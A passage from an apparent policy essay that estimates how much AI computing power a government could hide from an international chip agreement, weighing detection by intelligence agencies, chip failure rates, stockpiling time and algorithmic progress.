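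According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the same blog as Alexander's summary, the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. Such runs have often relied on ordinary internet connections. A government could do much better by laying private fibre between a dozen sites, but investigators could then try to trace the fibre too.

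### Why the true ceiling could be lower or higher

Public estimates of detection rely on the little that outsiders can see without legal powers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 systems and estimated that this covered only 10% to 20% of what existed. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages, recruit insiders and buy better images, and inspectors under an agreement would have the sellers' records. The most computing power a hidden program could hold should therefore be lower than open sources suggest.

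It is hard to say how far below. One commenter on AI Futures Project's scenario put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%, but gave no method. The commenter also doubted that any country except the United States or China could hide 100,000 accelerators, which seems right for countries without a chip industry.

The commenter also argued that accelerators mostly break after about five years, and did not recall the group's supplement addressing this. If the supplement leaves out chip failures, the effect of the omission is modest at the failure rates data centres report. At 4% a year with no repair, 500,000 H100e would fall to about 410,000 after five years and 330,000 after ten. At 9% a year, fewer than 200,000 would be left after ten years. That would matter to a program that needs more than a decade to succeed.

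A government might also hide more than either group assumes. AI Futures Project assumes China has one year to prepare, but Iran worked on centrifuges for 15 years before anyone exposed it. If a government gathered chips at the middle case's rate for three years, it would obtain 450,000 H100e and have roughly 300,000 working. Spreading out the purchases would make them less conspicuous, but more people would have to keep the secret for longer.

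Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards and ordinary processors out of their estimates. They also do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, which matters because either government could use its own agencies and companies to help with a deception.

Another commenter on the scenario expects the hidden stock to shrink. Officials who inherited the secret might change their minds, owners would be tempted to sell chips to a buy-back scheme, and intelligence agencies would accumulate evidence. But as algorithms improved, a dangerous model would also require less computing power. If better algorithms kept tripling each chip's effective computing power every year, as Epoch AI has estimated for recent progress, the effective computing power of a program losing 4% of its chips a year would still grow 2.9-fold a year. An agreement that slowed research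 would slow that growth, but only if the hidden program could not make the discoveries itself.
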